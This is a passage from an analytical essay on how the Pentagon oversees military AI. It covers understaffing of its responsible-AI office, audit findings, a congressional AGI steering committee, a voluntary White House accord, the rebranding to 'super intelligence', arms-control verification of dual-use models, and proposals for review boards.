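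The Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the Pentagon apply the principles. As of February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still incomplete. The division's council, where the services discuss problems with responsible AI, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

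Nobody expected the division's three people to check all 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The plan gives that work to the individual services and agencies, which have their own staff, while the division writes guidance, offers training and helps the services learn from each other. The shortage therefore does not show that nobody was testing the software, but it is worrying because it makes one service more likely to repeat another's mistake. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the council's absence that more collaboration could have helped with.

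The auditors also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten selected cannot represent all 378. Still, the officials were describing their own projects to an auditor, so they had little reason to exaggerate their failings.

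Two of the answers bear directly on general-purpose models. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit on the anonymous blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. It also reports that the Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the summary is accurate, the Pentagon lacked these tools on systems that secrecy closes to outside scrutiny, and could not always examine how the products it was buying worked.

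Even a well-staffed testing team can have conflicting duties. GAO describes a division whose task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers. Good testing can speed up adoption, since officers are more willing to use software they have reason to trust. But a team that must both promote a product and look for reasons to stop it will sometimes have to choose between those duties.

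The division's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report to the deputy secretary of defense under a 2021 memo meant to create an "empowered" office, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, one of its officials, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work much faster. Both could be right, because the office could deliver software faster and still be less able to tell senior people to wait.

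### The committee, the accord and the new name

In section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, study what rivals are doing, and draft a policy for adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate expires at the end of that year.

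The AGI committee's job is to plan for AGI, not to build it, but senior officers must now give Congress a report on the subject. The weakness is that defence officials will be assessing their own department's plans.

The White House has mostly left developers to oversee themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the evaluators, and there is no common testing method. The accord says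 that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, the four companies that received the Pentagon's 2025 awards, all signed. None of the four promises contains an exception for military models. But an evaluator without a security clearance cannot examine a model on a classified network, so outside evaluation may not cover the most serious military uses.

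On 13 November, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programmes and contracts continue as before, according to the department's announcement (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). According to Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules on responsible use are unchanged (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*).

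*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The term also makes military AGI projects harder to count. In AGI research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, and the 2020 survey included projects based partly on whether they aimed at AGI or superintelligence. An official can now use the word for software that finds trucks in drone video. A researcher who searched Pentagon documents for it would find hundreds of projects and learn almost nothing about which ones involved general intelligence.

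Better public information could make up for that. Experts have asked the Pentagon to publish more about the renamed office, as its predecessor used to do (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### When civilian and military versions look alike

Rules inside one country cannot reassure a rival. For that, states need an agreement that each can check, and dual-use technology makes checking difficult. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), arguing that the prospects for arms control depend on two properties of a technology.

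Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to verify an arms control agreement. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. A missile silo is recognizable in a satellite photograph, but if the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need to come much closer to detect cheating. The second is how thoroughly the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector will learn about unrelated matters, including military secrets.

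States can often cope with a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, or with one that is widely integrated into their militaries and economies. Uranium enrichment has only the first problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to get inside the plant, but a country has few such plants, and a visit to one reveals little about the rest of its military or economy. When a technology has both problems, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal too much for a government to accept. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern armament technologies and found strong support for this pattern, though judging how distinguishable or integrated a technology is takes some judgement.

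General-purpose AI is hard to inspect for military use. The same model can draft a hospital letter and rank targets, and an inspector could not tell from its weights which it will be used for next. Older architectures were easier to inspect. TacAir-Soar, for example, contained more than 5,000 readable rules about flying military aircraft, so an inspector could have seen what it was built to do.

Military ties make it harder to inspect a data centre without exposing secrets, because one that also runs models for the Pentagon holds military secrets as well as commercial ones. The effect depends on how closely the developer works with the military. An Office of Naval Research grant for research on memory adds no secrets, because the findings are published in journals.

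An agreement could avoid the first problem, distinguishing military from civilian uses, by limiting every very large training run, whoever funds it and whatever it is for. Inspectors would then count chips and computing time instead of judging intentions. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in 2025 would work roughly this way. The drawback is that states would also give up civilian benefits, which is why they usually want to separate the two uses. Inspectors would also still have to visit the data centres.

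A 2018 workshop on AGI and the great powers produced a more modest approach. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended starting with concrete, lower-stakes issues, so that states have working habits and institutions when they need them. They also raised the possibility of turning a race in capabilities into one in security, predictability and control. This is not a naive hope, because militaries have their own reasons to want predictable weapons, but a more reliable model is also more useful for attacks.

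### Less oversight, or more?

Critics can make a strong case that defence work escapes oversight. Both European instruments exclude it. In the United States, civilian agencies must submit inventories of how they use AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, according to a GAO review of generative AI across the government. Classification hides much of what remains.

The opposite argument is that military funding gives the public some levers of control that it lacks over a private company. A start-up that builds an AGI with its founders' savings doesn't have to answer to a programme officer, and no congressional committee approves its budget each year. Four of these levers need separate discussion because they are not equally strong.

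A funder can write a contract that makes payment conditional on tests, data and access. DARPA did this with CALO, its office assistant, which faced the same kind of test every year. That worked because DARPA was paying for the research itself. A customer who buys a finished model has less leverage, particularly if the supplier earns far more elsewhere, as the Air Force's complaint about opaque models suggests. The Pentagon could still learn to buy better. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

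The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Most civilian AI faces no similar check. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. GAO warned that if the shortage continued, the office would struggle to oversee the tests.

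Security rules such as vetting and restricted access can keep a model from being stolen, but they also reduce the number of people who might notice a fault in it.

**Congress** is the strongest of the four. It passes a defence authorisation act every year and can use each one to attach conditions. It barred a class of research in 1969 and more recently ordered the steering committee. The October audit began with a provision in a Senate committee's report.

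But Congress is slow to follow up. After a 2022 audit, the Pentagon accepted a recommendation to improve its AI strategy, and GAO closed that recommendation once a new strategy appeared in November 2023. Two others, on who is responsible for what and on identifying the AI workforce, remain open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. In September 2026 three senators sent a letter, a much weaker tool than a condition in a budget, expressing "growing concern" that defence agencies were putting speed ahead of governance.

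Asking for more reports may not help much either. The number that the Pentagon must send to Congress grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026), and officials now use AI to draft some of them. Michael has described cutting one from 200 hours of staff time to five. That makes sense if the report was pointless, but if it was supposed to make an official think about whether a system was safe, the time spent writing it may have been what made it useful.

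The levers mostly suit the looser military ties. A university project with an ONR grant has a programme officer, must disclose its funding in most public documents, and can publish its results, so it is probably easier to oversee than a private start-up doing the same work. How well a prototype can be overseen depends on whether the military or the supplier controls the tests. In weapons or command use, outsiders see very little, and the public depends on internal checks that the Pentagon has recently allowed to weaken. The claim that defence funding escapes oversight is therefore wrong for most of the academic projects in the 2020 survey, but largely right for a frontier model on a classified network.

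### Review boards and other remedies

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, suggests that boards review proposals for AGI research before the work starts, as boards already do to protect volunteers in medical research. Their responses could range from closer supervision to a ban. The legal scholar Richard Posner had earlier proposed a federal board that could forbid research in any field if it posed an undue risk to human survival.

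Stanford University has tried a milder version. Applicants to a large AI grant programme there had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it, and a panel of academics discussed the answers with them before the money was released. Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often.

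These results are encouraging about feasibility but are weaker evidence about safety, because they come from a few researchers describing their own work at a university that had volunteered. A panel also needs to know what to look for. A 2014 US policy on dangerous biology asked institutions to review certain experiments with 15 named agents and toxins, and its May 2025 replacement covers a much wider range. Nobody has an equivalent list for AGI, and a board that had to approve every project on memory or planning would soon approve them without much thought.

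Timing is a bigger difficulty for military research. Any reasonable board would approve the psychologist's grant to study attention. Any risk would come years later, when somebody connects a later version of her model to a torpedo. A review would do more good when a system changes hands or purpose, such as when a laboratory's work becomes a prototype for a military user or a unit wants to use office software in operations. The Pentagon already has to make a new decision at many of these points, so finding them would not require a new bureaucracy. Reviewers of classified work would need clearances, and they should not report to the officials who want the system delivered.

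Other remedies would be easier to adopt. The Pentagon has agreed to give its responsible-AI council a charter and to address the staff shortage, and it could turn the tenets from a memo into a binding instruction without Congress. These steps would improve internal checks but give outsiders no more information. Requiring an inventory of the Pentagon's AI uses, with the secret entries going only to the defence committees, would help legislators ask better questions. If Congress later writes the White House accord into law, it could require some of the outside evaluators to hold clearances, so that a company's military models receive the same examination as its civilian ones. Cleared evaluators would close the most serious gap, but the Pentagon and its suppliers also have the most reason to resist them.
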